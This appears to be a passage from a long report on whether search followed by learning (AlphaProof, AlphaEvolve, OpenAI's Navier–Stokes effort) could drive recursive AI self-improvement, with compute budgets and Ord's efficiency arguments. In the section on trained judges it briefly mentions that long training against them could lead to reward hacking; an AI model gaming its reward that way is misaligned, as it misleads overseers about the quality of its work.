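AlphaProof solved three of the five problems, each after two to three days of training on variants. One was the hardest in the competition, which only five human contestants solved. A separate DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Combinatorics was also AlphaProof's weakest subject on past Olympiads, where it solved 20 per cent of the problems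 even with the most computation, compared with 76 per cent in number theory.

Hubert and colleagues point out that competition problems draw on a fixed library of known concepts. Research mathematics also requires new concepts and a sense of which ones are interesting, and a proof checker provides no signal about either.

### A prover that repairs its own mistakes

AlphaProof learned nothing from its failed searches, although Lean reports what went wrong in each failed proof. Li, Tian and Wang (2026) use those reports in *Compile to Compress*. They noticed that a few kinds of error message account for most failures. Three kinds covered 52 per cent of failures on miniF2F by Kimina, an open prover. A model that learns to fix one kind of error can therefore apply the same repair to many unrelated problems.

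More attempts alone did little to help Kimina on harder problems. It proved 10 of 660 Putnam problems with 64 attempts at each, and the same number with 256.

Li and colleagues trained two open provers, Kimina with 8 billion parameters and another with 32 billion, to correct failed proofs using their error messages. They then used expert iteration, in which the prover attempts a training problem and keeps repairing its latest failure until Lean accepts the proof or the compute budget runs out. The successful repairs become new training examples, along with an equal number of proofs that worked the first time. Repeating this process matters because a prover that has learned to fix its old mistakes starts making different ones.

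On a new problem, the trained prover can start afresh or return to any earlier failed attempt. A second network, trained to rank failed attempts by how promising they are, guides that choice. The resulting provers achieved the best published scores on the Putnam problems for models of about their size with a similar number of attempts. Some of their repair skill came from a stronger model rather than from the loop, because Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations in the first set of training examples.

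### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

In many mathematical problems, the goal is to find the best example of something rather than a proof. If a computer can score examples, a search can keep partial successes and build on them, as evolution does.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in 2023, searches for programs. It starts with a simple program and repeats three steps:

1. It takes two of the better programs from a database, puts them into a prompt in order of score, and asks a language model to write a better one.

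2. An evaluator runs the new program and scores the result. It discards programs that crash, take too long or produce something invalid.

3. The database stores the new program with its score, as material for later prompts.

FunSearch divides its database into separate populations so that one early success doesn't dominate the whole database. It periodically deletes the weakest half of the populations and restarts them with programs from the others.

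FunSearch's best-known result concerns *cap sets*. In the card game Set, each of the 81 cards has four features, each with three possible values. Three cards form a set if, for every feature, they are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of cards that contains no set, and the largest has 20 cards. With eight features there are 6,561 cards, and the largest known cap set had 496 until FunSearch found one with 512.

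FunSearch searched for a short function that gives each card a priority, because the 2^6561 possible collections of cards are too many to search directly. A fixed program then went through the cards in order of priority and added each one to the collection unless it completed a set. Searching for a function greatly reduces the search space, and a person can read the winning function to see how the collection is built. Even so, a run needed around a million programs from the language model.

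AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses stronger Gemini models than FunSearch and can edit whole programs instead of a single function. It needs thousands of programs, while FunSearch needed about a million. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about 75 per cent of the time and improved on it about 20 per cent of the time. It also found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best was 49, from a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969. The saving grows with the size of the matrices, because larger ones can be divided into blocks and the same method applied at every level. With ten levels, enough for matrices with about a million rows, it saves 19 per cent of the multiplications.

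AlphaEvolve also produced practical results. One program recovered 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing capacity by assigning jobs to machines more efficiently. Another made an operation used to train Gemini 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

### Stored results and trained models

The language models in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve stay the same throughout. The prompts contain better examples as the database improves, but if the developers deleted the database, the next run would start from the beginning. The cap set result supports premises 1 and 3, because search found something new and the filter identified it. It does not test premise 2, because the model was not trained to retain the gain.

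A search can still make a lot of progress with a database. The database takes little compute, doesn't make the model worse at other things, and can be inspected by people. Its main limitation is that a program for building cap sets is of little use in a prompt about scheduling computing jobs, whereas training might teach the model something that applies to both.

Chen, Wang and Qu classify such methods partly by how long the improvement lasts. An improved answer is lost when the task ends unless something stores it. The effects of training on a single task usually last only as long as that task, as with AlphaProof's special training for one Olympiad problem. Changes from a general training phase stay in the model. AlphaEvolve also improved Gemini indirectly by cutting its training time by 1 per cent, though this speedup is far too small to drive an intelligence explosion. AlphaEvolve's developers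 described training the next base models on its discoveries as a natural next step.

Researchers at Stanford and other institutions released TTT-Discover in January 2026. The system keeps its best solutions to a problem and starts new attempts from them, as AlphaEvolve does. After each batch of attempts, it also updates the model's weights by reinforcement learning. Its training rule favours the few highest-scoring attempts over a good average, because the aim is to find one excellent solution.

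TTT-Discover beat AlphaEvolve on a problem of Erdős about dividing numbers into two groups, lowering the best known bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876. It also wrote faster programs for graphics chips than the best human entries in a competition. It used an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters and cost a few hundred dollars per problem. These results show that training can help a search on the same problem, but not that it makes the model better at other problems, which TTT-Discover wasn't designed to do.

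A loop of search and learning needs what a model learns on one problem to help it with others. ThetaEvolve, a similar system from late 2025, provides some evidence that this can happen. Its model had only 8 billion parameters, yet it improved on the best known results for two of AlphaEvolve's problems. After training on one problem, the model also made faster progress on some that it hadn't trained on, though the problems were closely related.

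### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians hadn't known whether a fluid that starts moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on it.

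OpenAI has disclosed that it asked some groups of AI agents to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. About 100 agents first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in around 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to this one and gave them that solution. It also used its programming tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and produced the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on this problem produced about 130 billion tokens, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that it cost millions of dollars.

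The agents built on each other's partial results, so the search didn't amount to 10,000 independent attempts and the formula for pass@k doesn't apply. In that respect it was closer to AlphaEvolve, but it used summaries of ideas instead of a database of programs. People also guided the search by choosing which problem got more agents and when to share ideas. OpenAI started the project after hearing rumours that others had solved two problems of this importance. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge dispute the credit. According to Scientific American, the proof follows a method similar to theirs, although OpenAI denies having seen their work.

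The checking is also public. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model weaker than the one that found the proof, took another 17 hours to write and verify a version in Lean. The translation problem is manageable here because there is only one statement to compare with the official problem statement, and many experts want to make that comparison.

The model had been in training since 28 August, and during the search OpenAI replaced it with a version that had trained for longer. If the extra training included the agents' own partial results, this one project contained the whole loop, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed what the model trained on or whether the replacement was important to the solution. The result is strong evidence for premise 1, that search finds outputs better than a model's usual ones, but only indirect evidence for the rest of the loop.

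### Hundreds of results from single prompts

A month later OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all produced by an unreleased model. This time OpenAI used little search of the kind that needs thousands of agents. It said that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems and that it made progress on 372, or about 9 per cent. It fully solved 63 per cent of those and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. Each result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which they estimate very roughly at 1 to 20 million tokens. A model can explore and abandon many approaches in that much text, so each attempt probably involved some search. It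 is hard to tell how much, because OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's work for only ten results.

The checking was less complete than for Navier–Stokes. About 42 per cent of the results came with a full proof in Lean, and four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), and 14 other proofs needed repairs. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for mathematics at this level. Even experts can misjudge such proofs. In February 2026, after other mathematicians had examined one of its model's ten proofs, OpenAI withdrew its earlier view that the proof was probably correct in its account of its First Proof submissions.

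Forecasters could interpret success with single prompts in two ways. A stronger model may be enough, with no need for compute-heavy search. Or the success may be the visible result of a successful loop of search and learning, since distillation is meant to let a model do in one attempt what once took many. AlphaProof's later versions also needed far less search than its earlier ones.

We can't tell which of these is right from what is known about OpenAI's training. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems is now standard, so it almost certainly contributed. OpenAI also reported in February that an internal model solved more of the First Proof problems as it trained. But a larger base model, better human-written data or longer reasoning could each explain part of the improvement, and OpenAI hasn't published how much each added.

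The October results could also supply the next round of training. About 156 of them, or 42 per cent, have Lean proofs, many on problems that no person had solved, and the proofs are valid even where the statement needs correcting. This is a tiny amount of data next to AlphaProof's 80 million statements, but the model made about one attempt per problem, and more attempts would probably produce more proofs. It is not known whether OpenAI has trained a model on these proofs. The company could measure how much the loop contributed by giving the base model the same 4,000 problems and the same computation. Yue and colleagues made this kind of comparison with much smaller models and easier problems.

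## How much compute the loop needs

The search for the Navier–Stokes proof cost OpenAI millions of dollars and produced one result. A loop of search and learning needs thousands or millions of successes per round, so premise 5, that the compute is affordable, depends on what each success costs.

### A budget for one round

To write a token, a language model does about one multiplication and one addition for each *active parameter*, meaning each parameter it uses for that token. Many large models use only some of their parameters at a time. A model with N active parameters therefore needs about 2N FLOP per token. Training on a token takes about 6N FLOP, because calculating how to change each weight adds about 4N to the 2N for running the model.

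Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters, writes 20,000 tokens per attempt, and solves a certain kind of hard problem once in a thousand attempts. Its developer wants a million correct answers to train on. The last row of the table gives the compute needed for *pretraining* the same model, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text.

| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
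| Write one attempt | 2 × 10^11 × 20,000 | 4 × 10^15 |
| Find one correct answer | 1,000 attempts | 4 × 10^18 |
| Find a million correct answers | 10^9 attempts | 4 × 10^24 |
| Train on those answers once | 6 × 10^11 × 20,000 × 10^6 | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| Pretrain on 15 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 | 9 × 10^24 |

Finding the answers costs about 333 times as much as learning from them. If T is the number of tokens in an attempt, the ratio is

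search / training = (2N × T / p) / (6N × T) = 1 / (3p)

N and T cancel, so the ratio depends only on the success rate p. Search takes more compute than training whenever fewer than a third of attempts succeed.

One such round takes a little under half as much compute as pretraining, so a company that can pretrain the model could probably also run a round. That is a tiny fraction of Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP for evolution. But 200 rounds of this size, about as many as in AlphaGo Zero's first run, would take as much compute as pretraining 90 such models.

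The price falls quickly as p rises.

| Success rate (p) | FLOP to find a million answers | Search cost / training cost | Search cost as a share of pretraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 8 × 10^21 | 0.7 | 0.09% |
| 10% | 4 × 10^22 | 3.3 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 4 × 10^23 | 33 | 4.4% |
| 0.1% | 4 × 10^24 | 333 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 4 × 10^25 | 3,333 | 444% |

If the first round raises p from 0.1 to 1 per cent, finding another million correct answers to the same problems takes a tenth as much compute. But the developer will want to move on to harder problems, where p will be low again. If p starts every round at 0.1 per cent, each round needs as much compute as the last, or more if harder problems need longer attempts.

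The developer can avoid most of this compute by choosing problems that are only slightly too hard. At a success rate of 10 per cent, even 200 rounds would use only slightly more compute than one pretraining run. The graded exercises that Shulman described save compute in this way, as do the systems that AlphaProof and Wilf and colleagues used to select problems of suitable difficulty. This approach works only if learning from easier problems helps the model solve the harder ones.

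The Navier–Stokes search is at the opposite extreme. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the size of its model, but if it had 100 billion active parameters, the 130 billion tokens would have taken about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, only 0.3 per cent of the pretraining compute in the table. A thousand results of this kind, however, would take nearly three times as much compute as pretraining.

### Costs outside the budget

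The budget assumes that the developer trains only on correct answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also trains on failures. Training on every attempt would take three times as much compute as the search, bringing the total for the million answers to 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. But the developer can skip groups in which every attempt fails, because they provide no training signal. With groups of 16 attempts and a success rate of 0.1 per cent, only 1.6 per cent of groups contain a success, so training on those groups adds about 5 per cent to the compute used for search.

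The compute needed to check an attempt depends on the checker. Running a few tests on a short program takes little, but a judge model of the same size as the model being trained would need about as much compute to read an attempt as that model needed to write it, which would double the compute for the search. If the judge also reasoned at length, it could use several times more. Supplying the problems can also take a lot of compute. Translating problems into formal statements for AlphaProof took more than its main training.

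The largest omission may be that chips are much less efficient at generating text than at training on it. During training, a chip can process all the tokens of a text at once. When a model generates text, each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip often sits idle while the weights load from memory.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero gives a rough idea of the difference. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, put its reinforcement learning at 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), or 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute. DeepSeek's base model has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts averaged 10,000 tokens, which is a guess, writing them and training on them took about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.5 per cent as much.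 On that guess, reinforcement learning took about eight times as much chip time, relative to pretraining, as its FLOP count would imply. If the attempts averaged 20,000 tokens, the gap would still be about fourfold. With a gap of four to eight times, the round at a success rate of 0.1 per cent would take two to four times as much chip time as pretraining.

### Exchanging search for training

A developer who wants better answers can use more compute once, in training, or use more on every question, in search. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much compute of one kind can replace the other in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board.

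Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, and saved 2,800 versions of them at different stages of training. A player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two-thirds of their games. On the largest board, a player with ten times as much training needed about a fifteenth of the search to reach the same strength. Conversely, ten times as much search was worth about seven times as much training.

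Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same improvement, and suggested why it didn't. Search has to improve play in only one position, while training has to improve it in every position that might come up. But a developer has to train the player only once. At the rate Jones found, training with ten times the compute uses an extra nine times the original training compute and saves fourteen-fifteenths of the compute for all later search. This reduces total compute if the player would otherwise use more than about ten times its original training compute on search. A widely used language model could easily exceed that amount.

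Search alone also gives diminishing returns. When Jones kept a network fixed and raised the size of its search from 1 position to 512, its strength rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Gains slow partly because no player can do better than perfect play, and probably also because a larger search still relies on the same network. A small search corrects mistakes that show up within a few moves. The remaining mistakes either lie deeper in the tree, where the number of positions grows exponentially, or come from errors the network makes everywhere, like KataGo's misjudgement of rings.

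When more search adds little strength, training on the search results offers a way to keep improving. In *Eric Jang*, Jang describes this as moving the first thousand simulations into the network, so that the next thousand start from a stronger player. Patel asked whether the steep early gains then return, and Jang didn't know. In Jones's experiments, more training kept reducing the search needed for a given strength until the player needed almost none. This is encouraging, but only for small boards.

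Jones also found that each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. If this continued from a 9 by 9 board to a 19 by 19 board, perfect play would take nearly 300 million times as much compute. The best possible result can therefore require an impractical amount of compute even when a loop improves smoothly.

### Being first and catching up

In his interview with Jang, Patel puts AlphaGo Zero's training at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, far more than any other AI system of its time used. Jang's final training run, years later, cost about $3,000. Jang hasn't said how many FLOP it used, but if a chip costs $2 an hour and does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, $3,000 buys about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1 per cent of AlphaGo Zero's total.

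However, AlphaGo Zero had only the rules of Go and its own games to learn from, while Jang trained a program against KataGo, which was already superhuman. At the time of the interview, Jang was still testing whether the new program could learn from scratch. Jang's *AutoGo* reports that the project's best model wins 77 per cent of its games against a recent version of KataGo, but this result is hard to interpret because a program trained to beat KataGo may partly be exploiting its weaknesses. Wang and colleagues' attackers beat KataGo that way and still lost to amateurs.

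KataGo itself is a fairer comparison, because it started from scratch. According to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, it trained for 19 days on at most 28 chips. It matched ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of one of AlphaZero's runs, with about a fiftieth of the compute. So better methods greatly reduced the compute the loop needs, even without a stronger program to learn from.

Jang's explanation is that doing something first always takes far more compute than catching up, because the first team is focused on getting any result at all. The first team also has no stronger system to copy. This matters for forecasts of superintelligence because a loop that goes beyond every existing system is always doing something first, as AlphaGo Zero was.

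### At most one bit per attempt

In October 2025, Ord gave two arguments that reinforcement learning makes poor use of compute. The first, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), concerns how much information a model gets from a pass or fail. If an attempt passes with probability p, the average information in the result, measured in bits, is

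H(p) = p × log2(1/p) + (1 − p) × log2(1/(1 − p))

At p = 0.5, this is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit, the maximum. At p = 0.001, a success carries about 10 bits but happens only once in a thousand attempts, and a failure carries 0.0014 bits. The average is 0.001 × 9.97 + 0.999 × 0.0014, or about 0.011 bits.

| Success rate (p) | Bits per attempt | Attempts per bit | Tokens per bit, at 20,000 per attempt |
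| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 20,000 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2.1 | 43,000 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 12 | 250,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 88 | 1.8 million |

Ord estimates that each token of human text gives a model about 3 bits of information for most of pretraining. At that rate, the 15 trillion tokens in the budget contain up to 5.6 terabytes. The verdicts on a billion attempts, at a success rate of 0.1 per cent, contain 1.4 megabytes but take nearly half as much compute to obtain.

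Longer tasks give an agent less feedback per token. Ord thinks an agent working at the limit of its abilities might write a million tokens before it learns whether it succeeded. A month-long project would provide only one bit of feedback.

Ord acknowledges several weaknesses in this argument. The figures are upper limits, and models may learn much less from either kind of training. A scoring system that gives partial credit can provide more than one bit. Information also varies in value. Much of what pretraining offers is trivia, such as the exact wording of a comment on a website, while a model can always use the knowledge that its answer was wrong.

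AlphaGo Zero shows another limit to the argument. The results of the 4.9 million games in its first run contained at most 0.6 megabytes of information, yet the program became superhuman. Its searches also reached the ends of games that were never played, but most of what it learned came from working out the consequences of the rules. Arbitrary facts can't be worked out this way, as Gwern argued. The bit limit is therefore a serious obstacle to learning new facts through RLVR, but a much smaller obstacle to reasoning better with facts the model already has.

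Ord explains the success of reinforcement learning by arguing that a small amount of information can produce a high level of skill in a narrow area. DeepMind's early systems for Atari video games became superhuman at single games, but training on one game usually made it harder for them to learn another. Ord expects models to improve on the tasks companies choose to train them on, but to gain fewer of the unplanned abilities that came from pretraining on all kinds of human writing.

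### Ten thousand times more training

The second argument, in Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?*, starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. They show how accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute used to answer questions, called *inference*. A roughly hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised accuracy from about 33 to 66 per cent, while a similar increase in inference compute raised it from about 20 to 80 per cent.

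The score rises by 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase in inference compute and by 16.5 for each tenfold increase in training compute. Raising the score from 20 to 80 per cent through training would therefore take about 3.6 tenfold increases, which Ord rounds to four. As a rule of thumb, matching a hundredfold increase in inference compute takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute, and matching a threefold increase takes about ten times as much.

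Ord found similar patterns in later models. OpenAI's chart for o3 shows accuracy rising from about 26 to 88 per cent as training increased 10,000-fold. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3.

Companies accepted this poor rate because they started with so little reinforcement learning. The table sets the cost of pretraining at 1.

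| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pretraining | Total training cost | Increase from the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 9% |
| 100% | 2 | 82% |
| 1,000% | 11 | 450% |

The first tenfold increase adds little to the total compute used for training, but the third multiplies that total by 5.5. A chart from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, suggested that its Grok 4 had already reached the third row by July 2025. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind. He wrote that there might be one more jump beyond GPT-5, but after that, scaling up reinforcement learning would require large increases in total compute. Further gains would have to come mostly from longer reasoning, which customers pay for every time they use the model.

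### Checking the figures

Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about a hundred times more pretraining compute. Citing Jones and Epoch AI, Ord equated a step of that size with 1,000 times more inference compute, and therefore with a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

Jones's own figures give a different number. A hundredfold increase in training reduced the search needed by a factor of about 225, so by Ord's squaring rule the equivalent increase in reinforcement learning would be about 50,000-fold. Ord gave a looser estimate in a February 2025 essay for Forethought, writing that ten times more inference is often worth between 3 and 10 times more pretraining. Jones's result puts that multiple at about 7, within Ord's range, and the later figure of 1,000 corresponds to a multiple near the middle of it. An exchange rate from small Hex boards may not apply to language models.

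The correction makes the estimate 20 times smaller without rescuing the plan, since no company can increase its training compute 50,000-fold any time soon.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) questions the slopes. OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' horizontal axes, the charts contain few points, and companies had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of their costs. Better methods and training tasks have probably made the curve steeper since then. If the slope doubled, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take about 100 times more reinforcement learning rather than 10,000 times, and training would give about the same return as inference.

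Epoch AI also argued that expensive reasoning gets cheaper over time. Reaching about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with one OpenAI model in April 2025 and 5 million with another that December. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimated very roughly that such costs usually fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

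However, it agreed with much of Ord's argument. When a model can already solve a task by thinking for longer, more thinking often seems more efficient than more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also lets models solve tasks that no amount of extra thinking could solve before, but largely by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs.

### Ceilings and how to raise them

Epoch AI's evidence for better methods came from Khatri and colleagues, who spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how reinforcement learning improves with compute. They trained models on a fixed set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, tested them on 1,000 similar ones, and fitted their success rates, R, with an S-shaped curve:

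R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, R0 is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling. Cmid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. If R0 is 0.2, A is 0.6 and B is 2, the success rate is 0.40 when C equals Cmid and 0.596 with ten times as much compute. Another tenfold increase would add less than half a percentage point.

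Khatri and colleagues fitted such a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the success rate at 100,000. The model kept improving for 7,400 updates, which supports premise 4, but the curve's accuracy also means that the improvement was heading for a limit.

Methods differ in the highest performance they can reach. Using more precise numbers in the final step of the model's calculations raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, in experiments where repeated runs differed by about 0.02. Longer attempts, larger batches and a larger model also raised it. The larger model beat the smaller one's final result after a sixth as much reinforcement learning. Other common adjustments mainly changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling. Some methods that looked better with little compute fell behind when given more.

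The ceiling also applies only to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, so a loop that keeps finding suitable new problems, or restarts from a larger base model, isn't bound by it. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling a little just by removing problems that the model already solved at least 90 per cent of the time.

Neither side of the argument about scaling can extrapolate very far from such curves. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute both fitted the existing data almost perfectly, because the S-shaped curve typically flattens only late in training. Predictions were highly reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, and less so in coding and planning, whereas Ord's calculation covers a millionfold increase.

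### Costs and progress in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, but this is only a rough guide because the rate depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate that the price per token at equal performance falls by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. In another estimate, the cost of a correct answer falls by a factor of 24.5 a year on a set of competition mathematics problems, but only 3.2 on the harder AIME.

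Falling costs help the loop directly, because most of its budget goes on writing attempts. If an attempt cost a tenth as much and was just as likely to succeed, the round that cost 44 per cent as much as pretraining would cost 4.4 per cent. But costs have fallen partly because small models are trained to imitate large ones, which makes existing abilities cheaper. The loop's most valuable searches may benefit less, because they use the strongest model on problems that no cheaper model can solve.

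Companies can't make up the difference by spending alone. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic was spending nearly $40 billion a year on compute in November 2026, and that rate was growing fourfold a year. A hundredfold increase would cost about $4 trillion a year, and a 10,000-fold increase about $400 trillion, several times the output of the world economy. Ord was right that companies can't repeat the enormous early increases in reinforcement learning.

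Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 FLOP, including some of the most capable at the time. Ord had put the pretraining of 2025's leading models at about 10^25. So total training compute grew less than about tenfold, while models went from winning competitions for school students to solving famous open problems. Ord's calculation didn't account for better algorithms because it held the methods fixed.

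Kaplan's comparisons also suggest that reinforcement learning was more effective than Ord thought. According to oaoage's summary in *Anthropic の研究* (2026), GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of capability. GPT-4.5, which predicted text better, scored 137. A 6.5-point gain accompanied the tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from o1 to o3, while a 10-point gain accompanied the increase in pretraining from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, also roughly tenfold by Ord's account. By Ord's rule, the first gain should have been about a third of the second. These are single comparisons between models that differed in other ways, so they are weak evidence about the true rate.

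It is also unclear how much of the algorithmic progress came from the loop. Better training problems and better answers written by earlier models would let a company get more from the same compute, but so would a more efficient network design, which has nothing to do with search.

Compute still matters as algorithms improve, because researchers need it to find better ones. Khatri and colleagues used 400,000 GPU-hours in total. Their longest run took 100,000, and they used most of the rest on experiments to find which methods were worth scaling up.

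## Tasks without a fast and reliable check, AI research among them

Search followed by learning has made the most progress in Go, mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an attempt quickly. Premise 6 requires the method to work on the tasks that matter, and many of those have no such check.

For some tasks, such as writing a 600-word newspaper explanation of a scientific dispute, quality is a matter of judgment. No program can reliably distinguish a clear explanation from one that only sounds clear, and two good editors may prefer different drafts. The search-and-learning loop can then only train a model towards somebody's opinion, including the mistakes in it.

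In other cases the answer is clear but takes a long time to get. A company that wants a longer-lasting battery can measure exactly how much capacity a cell loses, but only after building the cell and charging it repeatedly for months. If each round of search and learning required a three-month test, it would take about 50 years to complete as many rounds as AlphaGo Zero's first run, which had nearly 200. Testing thousands of cells at once would make each round more informative, but the rounds would still have to run in sequence, because each search starts from the model that learned from the previous one.

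Developers try to get round these obstacles by scoring work against written criteria, training models to judge it, and building environments where models can practise. They also hope that skill learned on checkable tasks will carry over to tasks that lack a fast and reliable check.

### Written criteria and trained judges

The newspaper's editor could replace "Is this a good explanation?" with ten narrower questions, such as whether the draft describes the main experiment correctly and whether it defines its technical terms. A judge model would check the draft against each question, and the draft's score would be the number it passes.

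Suppose a good draft meets nine of the ten criteria and a mediocre one meets six. If the judge gets each question wrong 10 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the good draft scores higher 92 per cent of the time, the two tie 6 per cent of the time, and the mediocre draft scores higher only 2 per cent of the time. Partial credit also gives more information than the single pass or fail that worried Ord.

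Snorkel AI's *PaperBench* (2026) describes how OpenAI applied this approach to AI research. An agent receives one of 20 machine-learning papers and must write the code and rerun the experiments from scratch. OpenAI split the grading of the 20 papers into 8,316 requirements, so an agent that prepares the data correctly but gets the training wrong still earns partial credit.

Written criteria reward only the qualities someone thought to list. A draft can meet every criterion and still be tedious, and training on the scores will not fix that.

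A trained judge learns from people's overall preferences instead, so nobody has to list what makes a draft good. DeepSeek used such judges to train R1 on general requests, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in the final round of reinforcement learning, because longer training against them could lead to reward hacking. By comparison, it trained R1-Zero for 10,400 updates against automatic checks.

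Judges can also be inconsistent. The research institute Ai2 tested whether language models can tell if a research idea is new, and reported in *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* that small changes to the set-up could produce very different verdicts. A loop that trained on such verdicts would partly learn the details of the set-up.

### Environments to practise in

A practice environment imitates part of a job by supplying a task, the tools to do it and a way to score the result. Its designers choose tasks that produce results within hours. *InnovatorBench*, for example, offers 20 tasks from language-model research, such as filtering training data and designing rewards, and a platform on which agents can run the experiments.

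In Lorup's simulated investigations, which are environments of this kind, practice on one laboratory task did not clearly improve performance on a related one. If skills stay that narrow, developers will need a great many environments.

Good environments take a lot of work to build. The eight tasks in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of research skill, took an estimated average of 30 hours each to design and build. At that rate, a million tasks would take about 15,000 working years. AlphaProof, by comparison, practised on 80 million statements. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) notes that some data companies already sell tasks meant specifically for AI that improves AI. Models could write environments too, but somebody would still have to check that a high score in them meant good work.

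### Whether skill carries over

The lack of a fast and reliable check would matter less if training on mathematics and code also improved models at other tasks, but the evidence for this is mixed. R1-Zero became much better at mathematics but worse at following instructions, and DeepSeek needed other training data to correct this.

Results from outside AI research suggest that some research skills carry over better than others. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than those the political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

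Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, found a similar split on a larger scale. They gave six models the literature of four research areas up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published research but matched its concrete approaches far less well. This comparison measures resemblance to human researchers' work, however, and a proposal that nobody pursued in 2026 may still have been good.

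These comparisons can't separate the effect of training on mathematics from everything else that went into the models. Researchers who train models disagree about what to expect. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra said progress could stall if models became extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or a training environment, but a gap persisted between those and real work. He thought this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already generalises to some extent in practice. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed that progress could stall this way. He described a cycle in which each new model amazes people, who then spend a month discovering where its judgment is poor or it can't check its own work.

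### Why AI research is the decisive case

A model that learned to do AI research could improve the loop of search and learning by finding better search methods, stricter filters or cheaper ways to train. It might even find better ways to handle tasks without a check. Unlike success in legal writing, for example, success in AI research could therefore lead to progress in many other fields.

AI research is easier to check than most work. Many of its questions can be answered by measuring something, such as how well a model predicts text, and a small experiment can produce that measurement within hours. But researchers have no such check on which questions are worth asking.

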